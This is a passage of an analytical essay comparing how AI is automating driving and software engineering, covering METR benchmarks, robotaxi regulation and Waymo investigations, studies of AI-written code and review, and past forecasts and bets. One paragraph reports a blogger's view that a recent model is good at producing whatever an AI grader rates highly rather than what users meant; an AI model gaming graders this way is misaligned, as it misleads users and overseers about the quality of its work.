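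The premise can also fail within software. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. In its comparison of fields, METR reports no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. This is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of the scarcity argument, since clients generally pay more for scarce time and skills. METR had expected price to reflect the hours a job takes and does not know why it didn't predict success. The result covers one model on one benchmark, so it gives some reason to doubt the premise but does not refute it.

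### Fifty hours of practice

Driving seems to fit Moravec's paradox well, because people learn it so fast. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice before the road test. But a 16-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has already spent far longer seeing and moving:

16 × 365 × 14 ≈ 82,000 hours

Driving practice adds less than 0.1% to a learner's waking hours. A learner already knows that a child may run after a ball, and that a parked car with someone at the wheel may pull out. The 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's scaling study are almost 9,000 times California's minimum for practice, but only about five times the learner's waking life. The models in that study were also given the positions of other road users, so they did not have to learn to detect them. The comparison is meant only to show how much of the skill a learner brings to the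 first lesson, since an hour of childhood is not equivalent to an hour of driving.

People don't write most of this knowledge down, because nobody needs to be told it. But programmers have written down much of what they know and posted a lot of it online. This may be at least as good an explanation as evolution for why machines learned to code so quickly.

Some parts of driving were easy for machines early on. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while people worked the throttle and brakes. Driverless rides for the public came 25 years later. Developers spent much of that time on situations where staying in the lane is not enough, and on matching people's reliability. People find driving easy, but they are also extremely good at it. On average, a vehicle in the United States is in one police-reported crash per 301,000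 miles, or about 10,000 hours of driving at 30 miles an hour.

### What makes work hard for a machine

A single scale of difficulty would not show these differences, so the table compares the two jobs on seven features that can make work hard for a machine.

| | Driving | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving an open physical world | All the time, through imperfect sensors | Seldom, since code is exact text |
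| Acting in real time | A new decision every fraction of a second | Usually minutes or hours to spare |
| Other people's behavior | Quick predictions about strangers, nearly all of whom want to avoid a crash | Slow coordination with colleagues and customers, and attackers who look for flaws |
| Range of distinct tasks | One task in an endless variety of situations | Many tasks that have little in common |
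| Length of plans | Several seconds, plus a route | Minutes to years |
| Clarity of the goal | Clear, apart from comfort and courtesy | Anything from exact to unknown |
| Checking the result | Anyone can recognize a crash, but measuring rare ones takes millions of miles | Fast where good tests exist, slow or disputed elsewhere |

Driving is harder in the first two rows. Agents that operate a computer through its screen show how much perception can matter. Their work is otherwise much like a coding agent's, yet METR found far shorter horizons for them. OSWorld, a benchmark paper, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so an agent could know which button to press and still miss it. Perception isn't the whole explanation, however, since horizons were also short on WebArena, a benchmark where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a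 picture of it. Computer use was only about two years behind software. The delay could well be longer for driving, because a robotaxi faces a much messier world than a screen, but the example gives no reason to think that weak perception is a permanent barrier.

Software is harder in the rows on range, planning and goals. OpenAI's agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to run finished models. OpenAI puts their success rate at launching training runs in between, at 35%. Because success varies this much across tasks done by one group of researchers, an average success rate for "software engineering" would mostly depend on which tasks were included.

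Long plans are hard only when later steps depend on earlier ones, which is seldom true of a long drive. METR's video results show the same pattern: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of less than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times the length, but the questions about them were not much more complicated, and METR suspects that answering them took hardly any more steps. But in a software project, a poor choice of database in the first week can make work harder a year later.

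An agent can be brilliant at solving problems and still misunderstand the goal. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but very bad at telling what the user wanted. Zvi adds that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's opinion, and some users like the model, but one would expect this kind of weakness from heavy training against automatic graders.

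METR's main software tests include few of these difficulties. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences from real work that METR had acknowledged. No task involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a mistake. A driving test with the same gaps would take place on an empty road. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because much paid programming is well specified and testable, and agents have also improved at OpenAI's real tasks. The objection is much stronger for the parts of the job that the tests leave out.

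### METR's judgment tasks

METR tried to measure some of those parts in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. It chose tasks that matter for automating AI research and depend on judgment.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Besides writing the code, the designer of an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and anticipate how a system might get a good score without having the ability in question. An engineer who decides what a new product should do, and how to tell whether it works, has a similar problem. Driving has no real equivalent, because the passenger chooses the destination and the law sets most of the rules.

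In another task, models only had to score existing philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This failure may matter more than the first for the pace of progress, because developers could train models on open-ended work if they had a reliable automatic judge. A model that misjudges arguments would reward the wrong ones, much as a faulty test rewards broken code.

Both results are limited evidence. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and most competent software engineers would probably not impress them either. Scores for philosophical arguments depend on what counts as a good argument, and people disagree about that far more than about whether a program runs.

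Models are also getting better at this work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR's staff to use it. Two verbal grades a year apart are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

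### The parts that may prove harder than driving

Two kinds of software work seem most likely to be harder than driving. One is deciding what to build when customers cannot say exactly what they want. The other is making design choices whose drawbacks appear only years later, such as how to organize a large system so that other people can change it safely. Both lack the quick, agreed signal of failure that a crash or a failed test provides. TechRadar's account of the OpenAI data is consistent with this, since it lists research judgment, software quality and planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses and reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

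Peterman may therefore be right that some of software engineering is harder to automate than driving, but the scarcity of people who can do the job is a poor reason for thinking so. Writing code is the part of the job that few people can do, yet AI has learned it quickly. Working out what a customer needs may take the longest to automate, even though many people who have never programmed are good at it.

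The opposing view is that general models will learn to do this work too. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. Until about a decade earlier, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and machines couldn't, such as identifying an object in a picture or transcribing speech. AI then matched people on the long-standing benchmarks for both, and many prominent claims about what only people could do soon turned out to be false. Anyone who claimed in 2025 that only people had judgment would since have seen models move closer to METR's bar. Zvi goes further in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and sees a substantial chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, or even do every digital task, though Zvi puts the chance of the former at under 50%.

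The record Karnofsky describes is impressive, but it comes mostly from tasks with answers that people can agree on, which made them usable as benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about work where experts disagree about the quality of the result. If skills that models learn from checkable tasks carry over to work that nobody can check quickly, then no part of software engineering may stay harder than driving for long. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task suggests that some skills are carrying over, but it is too coarse to show how fast.

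## From a capable system to a replaced worker

An AI system that could do the whole job would still put nobody out of work until employers or customers chose it over a person. To replace drivers, a driverless taxi service needs government permission and one car for every 20 to 25 daily rides. A company can use a coding agent without either, but someone there still has to decide what the agent should build and be responsible for the result.

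### Federal rules for cars, state rules for driving

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, while states decide whether and where a company may run it without a driver. NHTSA sets performance requirements, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short. None of these requirements covers how well an automated system drives. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency acknowledged this in July when it ruled on Zoox's robotaxi, and added that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

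A driverless car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors needs no approval from NHTSA, as Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026) explains. This covers Waymo's current fleet. Zoox's vehicle has none of these parts, so the company had to ask for an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox had only 105 demonstration vehicles at the time. It can now charge for rides, which it needs to do to reach limited service.

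Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, without asking regulators first, and began public rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA promptly opened an audit of about 1,000 of the vehicles to find out whether Tesla had relied on temporary human controls to certify them, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). Existing rules still require a foot-operated brake, for example. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* reports that Tesla faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it did not answer fully.

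These federal obstacles concern equipment, and the government is removing them. NHTSA has begun rewriting eight standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first performance standards for automated driving, which could eventually create a new obstacle for companies whose cars drive badly.

States have more power over the driving itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways by changing its permit on 11 November 2026. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the DMV cited the construction zone incidents and a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars as they deliberately slowed traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV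 has no authority.

The ban can make trips longer and more expensive than with Uber or Lyft, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out. To get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so better driving would remove this limit.

A capable system might not be enough to replace drivers in Washington, D.C., where the law still requires a human safety driver. In November, a council committee rejected a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028. The vote was 3–3, according to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, which opposes the decision. Zachary Parker, who voted against the bill, cited its effects on existing jobs. The sponsor had already capped the number of cars at 200 per company and 800 citywide, and had added bargaining rights for Uber and Lyft drivers.

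Safety was also an issue. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* quotes the incoming mayor, Janeese Lewis George, who said the city should not be "a guinea pig". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in July that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. More evidence like this might persuade Lewis George, but it would not answer Parker's objection, because driverless taxis threaten more driving jobs as they become safer and cheaper.

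### School buses, emergency crews and liability

Several federal investigations are examining whether Waymo has fixed known problems. On 9 November NHTSA began reviewing 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's recall the previous December had stopped them passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

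The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, is conducting a separate inquiry. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the board's preliminary findings, which show how a person can cause a driverless car's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

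Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin by January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that human drivers there had once committed more than 10,000 a year, a number the school district says it has since reduced. The totals are weak evidence of who drives better around school buses, because human drivers encounter far more of them.

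Crash rates can miss the harm done by a driverless car that blocks a fire engine, because the car may never touch another vehicle. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers. The agency wanted changes by the end of that month, according to KPRC AM 950's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

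Liability also changes when nobody is driving. After an ordinary crash, an injured person usually makes a claim against the driver and their insurer. If a driverless taxi is at fault, the claim goes to the companies that built or operate it, which have far more money. In the opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) argues that the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars is the industry that profits from car accidents.

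That seems exaggerated, at least for Waymo. The Swiss Re study found 92% fewer injury claims per mile than for human drivers. If the average payout were the same, injury claims would cost Waymo 8% as much per mile. The average payout would have to be 12.5 times as large to cancel out the advantage:

1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5

A large verdict could still ruin a small operator that did not yet have such a record. The original D.C. bill would have required $5 million in insurance and a $6 million three-year permit. Waymo could afford both much more easily than a startup.

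### Buying millions of cars

Even with permission to operate, a robotaxi company needs vehicles for each new area, along with somewhere to charge, clean and repair them. Waymo has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and has recently extended its service there to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and El Segundo.

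The price of the car matters less per ride than one might expect. Suppose a robotaxi costs $100,000, lasts five years and provides 22 rides a day:

$100,000 ÷ (5 × 365 × 22) ≈ $2.50 per ride

In 2024 Elon Musk said Tesla aimed to sell the Cybercab for $30,000 or less, which would bring the cost of the car down to about 75 cents a ride. A human driver who earned $25 an hour and completed two rides an hour would cost $12.50 a ride. The $100,000, the car's life and the driver's earnings are guesses, and the calculation leaves out depots, electricity and repairs. But a driverless taxi could have several dollars of such costs per ride and still be cheaper than one with a driver.

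But the operator has to pay for each car before it earns anything, which is a serious obstacle at a national scale. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter with roughly 3,800 cars, or about 53,000 miles per car per year. At that rate, covering half of all US miles would take more than 30 million cars, which would cost over $900 billion even at Musk's price. Not all of this would be extra spending, because robotaxis would replace some cars that people would have bought anyway. However well the software drove, factories would still need years to build that many cars.

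### Deciding, executing and delivering

Software has hardly any of these obstacles. A programmer doesn't generally need a license, and an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. If AI's ability alone determined which workers were replaced, software engineers should have been among the first to lose their jobs.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide software work into three layers. Engineers first decide what to build, then design and write the code, and finally test, release and maintain it. AI has compressed the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outer two resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

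Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone must find out what users need, weigh it against the organization's priorities and the law, check the product, and answer for it if it fails. They say this work requires a deep understanding of the code and of the business it serves. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, they think that shipping critical software nobody fully understood would threaten the survival of most organizations.

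Writing code was also a smaller part of the job than many people assume. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found estimates of developers' coding time ranging from 9% to 61%. The effect of instant coding depends heavily on which estimate is right:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.10

1 ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.56

If coding took no time at all, engineers at the low end would get only 10% more done, while those at the high end would get more than two and a half times as much done. The argument that coding was never the bottleneck is therefore much stronger for engineers at the low end.

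### Layoffs and slower hiring

Layoffs that companies blame on AI often have other causes, according to the essay in AI as Normal Technology. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to new ways of working with AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings. The press also linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI, until the company's chief executive said that none were related to AI.

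Since March 2025, New York State's mass-layoff notices have included a box for companies to check if AI was involved. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had checked it. The 46 workers it was laying off were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people covered by the notices. Companies might have reasons not to check the box, but executives who credit AI in front of investors would have little reason to hide it from the state.

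Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because a company that needs fewer engineers can hire fewer and wait for existing staff to leave. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. The data leave out self-employment, so some of the shortfall may be engineers who started their own businesses.

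A loss of 3 points a year is far from replacement, but it is not trivial. The profession would be about 11% smaller after four years, and half as large after about 23 years, than it would otherwise have been. Coding agents were not in wide use for most of the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the estimate may understate their current effect.

### A company that doubled its code changes

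*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened inside one company as agents took over the coding. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

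The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months to estimate how output would have changed anyway. The main analysis covered the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months.

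Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase was gradual, even though everyone had access to the tools, and grew as developers gained experience with them. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, which was hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

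Developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. But the people who reviewed the changes could not keep up:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

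The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and AI tools reviewed much of the rest.

This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. Neither measure would detect an undiscovered security hole, or code that will be hard to change in three years. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the researchers treat the gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

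### More code, few more releases

A pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users. They combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because current developers with no visible AI use might be using it privately.

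The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can make up for a lack of the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input could make up for the other at all.

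A simplified version with a single stage shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If code (C) and human effort (H) are equally important, output (Y) is:

Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If C and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while people work as before raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. Output can rise further only if H increases, either with more people or with AI that can do their part of the work.

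The estimate of 0.25 reflects the tools and habits of 2022 to 2026, and it could change as agents take on reviewing and releasing code. The study also followed developers who chose to adopt AI, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Releases are a crude measure of output, because a release can contain anything from a single bug fix to a year's worth of new features. If AI led developers to put more into each release, the 30% would understate the gain.

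### Which limits could fall

Some of the limits in both fields would disappear if AI were good enough, but others depend on law, money or authority.

| Limit | Would a more capable system remove it? |
|---|---|
| California's freeway ban | Yes, if Waymo can show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles |
| D.C.'s requirement for a safety driver | Partly, since some of the opposition concerns jobs |
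| Federal rules on pedals and mirrors | No, NHTSA has to change them |
| Building and paying for the fleet | Mostly not |
| Finding out what customers need | Probably |
| Reviewing and testing code | Largely |
| Answering for failures | No, but this may not require many engineers |

Narayanan and Kapoor are least convincing about checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84% in little more than a year, while the share reviewed by any human fell by 21 percentage points. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries also suggest that machines can do more of the checking. Machine checking may miss things, but better models and tests would reduce that problem.

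Understanding a codebase also seems to be at least partly a matter of capability. In the same study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Old code often contains decisions that nobody wrote down, which an agent would have to work out. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the whole difference.

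Deciding what to build takes both skill and authority. AI may learn the skill of finding out what a hospital's billing staff need, but a more capable model does not automatically gain the authority to choose whether the hospital should favor patients or insurers when a charge is disputed. A hospital manager already has that authority. If an agent could turn the manager's decision into working software, a person would still make the decision, but the hospital might need fewer engineers.

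Accountability is harder to dismiss. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Own the Outer Loop* (2026) that someone must be able to explain what an agent changed, why the change was safe, and what happens if that judgment is wrong. InfoQ (2026) describes one approach in which engineers would write precise specifications and check the results against evidence instead of reading every line. They would remain accountable for both the specifications and the results. The same article notes that five people can agree on a program's purpose but fifteen usually can't, which suggests smaller teams.

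Driverless taxis show that a company can take responsibility for work that no individual supervises. Nobody at Waymo approves each turn, but the company holds the permit, pays for damage and answers to the regulator when its cars pass stopped school buses. Regulators and insurers can judge Waymo by its record over hundreds of millions of similar miles. A new booking system has no such record because nobody has run it before. Software companies might therefore still need people who understand each product after robotaxi companies no longer need people who understand each trip. That is a reason to keep some engineers, but how many is unclear.

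### The case for full replacement

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the near future. They point out that compilers already generate almost all machine code, the instructions a processor runs, yet employment of software engineers kept growing. They expect coding agents to have a similar effect at first, with engineers spending more of their time on planning, testing and coordination.

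They disagree about whether this will last. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to eventually do everything a software engineer does, once developers can train it in environments as rich as a real workplace. Engineers might then move into product management or leadership, until AI can do those jobs too. Replacing engineers completely would take an AI that could handle nearly any responsibility a person has at a computer. Software engineering could therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate but one of the last it automates completely.

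Mechanize sells training environments, so it has a financial interest in the view that better ones will solve the problem. But its prediction is consistent with the evidence so far, including continued growth in employment. The two sides would disagree only about what happens once AI can decide and deliver as well as execute. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that capability alone will not get past the deciding and delivering layers, but data from a period when agents still did both poorly cannot settle whether they are right.

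### A taxi without a driver, an engineer with an agent

A driverless taxi removes the driver from every trip it makes. If a full-time driver provides 80 rides a week, which is a guess, Waymo's estimated 540,000 to 650,000 weekly rides would take about 7,000 to 8,000 drivers. Fewer drivers than that have lost work, since some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home. The service also creates work in remote assistance, cleaning and repairs, but far fewer hours of it than the driving it replaces, if the earlier estimate for remote assistance is roughly right.

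Coding agents have so far changed the mix of work engineers do without replacing them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI was involved in about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, but developers still submitted them and were responsible for them. Managers' output rose by about 86%, the largest proportional increase of any group, perhaps because agents let people who had written little code contribute more.

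Lower prices would affect employment differently in the two fields. Cheaper robotaxi rides would attract more passengers, but none of the extra rides would need a driver. People would also order more software if it were cheaper, but for now each new project needs someone to decide what it should do and check that it works. If each engineer ships 30% more releases, employment holds steady as long as demand for releases also rises 30%.

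Narayanan and Kapoor think demand could grow even faster than that. App store data give little support for this so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps had not. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The study did not cover software that companies build for their own use, where much of the extra demand may be.

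## What forecasters expected, and whether driving's delays are a guide to software

Forecasters often don't say whether they expect AI to become able to do a job or to put people out of work. The difference matters when scoring old forecasts about driving and programming, because AI can now do much of both jobs but hasn't replaced most workers in either.

### Economists and AI researchers

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so much information that Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone working out the rules. Their view was reasonable in 2004, when no car finished DARPA's desert race. It looked doubtful by 2010, when Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on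 board to take control if needed, and in 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. Levy and Murnane were right that hand-written rules would be a poor way to automate driving, but they did not foresee that a network could learn from examples instead.

By 2013 drivers were a standard example of workers at risk from automation. In *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 US occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged 70 occupations by hand. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest, based on nine features of each job, such as how much originality or manual dexterity it requires.

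| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 69% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |

Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible within "perhaps a decade or two", or by about 2033. They did not predict how many people would lose their jobs. They were right that AI would carry passengers without supervision before it delivered software without supervision, but the 4.2% chance of automation they gave application developers already looks far too low. Their model treated originality as a barrier to automation, and developers need a lot of originality.

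Frey and Osborne's distinction between two kinds of software job has held up better. They thought programmers were about eleven times as likely to be automatable as application developers. In the official US classification of jobs, a programmer writes code from specifications that a developer or someone else has written. Coding agents have since taken over much of the code writing, but people still decide most of what to write.

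In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined answers of 352 AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2027 machines could do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was about whether this would be feasible, not whether companies would do it. The researchers also expected AI to take about eight years to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, but it took at most five, since Copilot could write such programs in 2021. The date for truck driving looks too early, because no driverless system in late 2026 can go everywhere a trucker goes.

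In Grace's 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Agents now routinely attempt jobs like this, so AI is more likely to reach that milestone before 2028 than after. The researchers seem to have been too pessimistic about code and too optimistic about driving, though the comparison is uneven because sorting a list is a tiny part of a programmer's job, while truck driving is a whole occupation.

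### Promises from carmakers and bets by outsiders

Some of the least accurate forecasts about driving came from people who were building the cars. *Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*, a thread on an investors' forum, lists several by Elon Musk. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving basically a solved problem. He thought complete autonomy, safer than a human driver, was less than two years away, and that regulators would need at least another year. That October he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla gave no such demonstration. It first carried passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026, nine and a half years after Musk had predicted a wait of about three, and the service was still small and confined to one city.

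Musk also predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both doubted this. Brooks reports that Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped driverless cars would be common enough by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a license.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes, from experience, that everyone close to the technology was too optimistic. In *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) explains that in early 2016 he bet at even odds that people in ten US cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. About a dozen people took the bet. Nearly everyone he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving thought it was crazy. He lost, and now thinks he should have said 30% to 40%. But he also thinks that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as the 60% he gave.

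After losing, Christiano estimated that it would take another two and a half years, until early 2026, to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo was operating in ten cities by April 2026, according to Philadelphia magazine's *Philly’s Driverless Future Is Here, Whether We’re Ready or Not* (2026). Some of them may not be among the 50 largest, but his second forecast was close. Reaching ten cities took about ten years instead of seven, a much smaller error than Musk's.

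### A nap between Washington and Philadelphia

In 2010 the writer Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed and bet him $500. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) reproduces the terms. Avent would win if, on the girl's 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driver's license could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, D.C., give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap, and wake up there three or four hours later. The car could be a taxi or a private vehicle, but it had to be generally available, not a prototype or part of a limited trial. Nobody could help guide it, either in the car or remotely.

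The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won because the trip was impossible at both ends. Masley explains in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* that Washington had no legal path to a commercial driverless service. In Philadelphia, Waymo was still mapping the streets with human drivers and needed state approval.

The ban on remote help might have defeated Avent even without these legal obstacles. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles. If such stops happened at random, the chance of completing a 140-mile trip without one would be:

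e^(−140 ÷ 206) ≈ 51%

Waymo's California miles include a lot of city driving, so the rate could be quite different on the highway to Philadelphia. Lee and Avent might also have argued about whether a remote assistant who answers a question counts as guiding the car.

Lee expected law to cause much of the delay. National Review quotes his argument that juries would award far more against a car company than against an ordinary driver, even if the company's cars were safer on average, so companies would wait until their cars were much safer than human drivers. He also expected regulators to be timid, because they would be blamed more for a death caused by a car they had approved than for deaths they had failed to prevent. Liability has not stopped Waymo, whose cars cause few injury claims, but Lee's description of regulators fits Washington well.

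He had also doubted that self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s, but when he won the bet, passengers in Phoenix had been riding in them for more than five years. The bet depended on whether one trip was both possible and legal, so its result is poor evidence of how well the cars could drive.

### The analogy as an argument

Driving looked nearly solved for about a decade before the public could ride without a driver in more than a few places. Coding by AI looks nearly solved now, and some people conclude from driving's history that AI will need many more years before it can do software engineering by itself. That conclusion is reasonable only if whatever delayed driving will also delay software.

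| What delayed driving | Does it apply to software? |
|---|---|
| A system that usually works can hide rare failures | Yes, agents can also look reliable until a rare failure does serious damage |
| People must keep watching until serious failures are extremely rare | For some products, but tests and rollbacks limit the harm in many others |
| Real mistakes are dangerous, and evidence about rare ones takes years to collect | Hardly at all for code that a computer can test |
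| For years, developers had no method that turned data and computing power into better driving | No for testable code, possibly yes for work that requires judgment |
| Time horizons grew slowly, at least for Tesla | No at 50% success, unclear at high reliability |
| Each new city needs cars and permits | No |
| The hardest parts of the job were missing from early demonstrations | Yes, especially deciding what to build and making designs that last |

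The analogy with driving is strongest for software work that nobody can check quickly, where developers of coding agents lack some of the advantages they have elsewhere. It is weak for writing code to a clear specification, and agents already do much of that work.

Christiano objects to the second row in particular. He argues that driving depends unusually on vigilance, even for people, because most of it is easy but a driver must avoid mistakes in the rare hard moments. A software engineer can think before acting and test the result. Christiano therefore sees little basis for expecting reliability to delay the automation of software engineering as much as it delayed that of driving, and he warns against drawing a general rule from one example. He does accept that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much larger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expects the same throughout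 machine learning.

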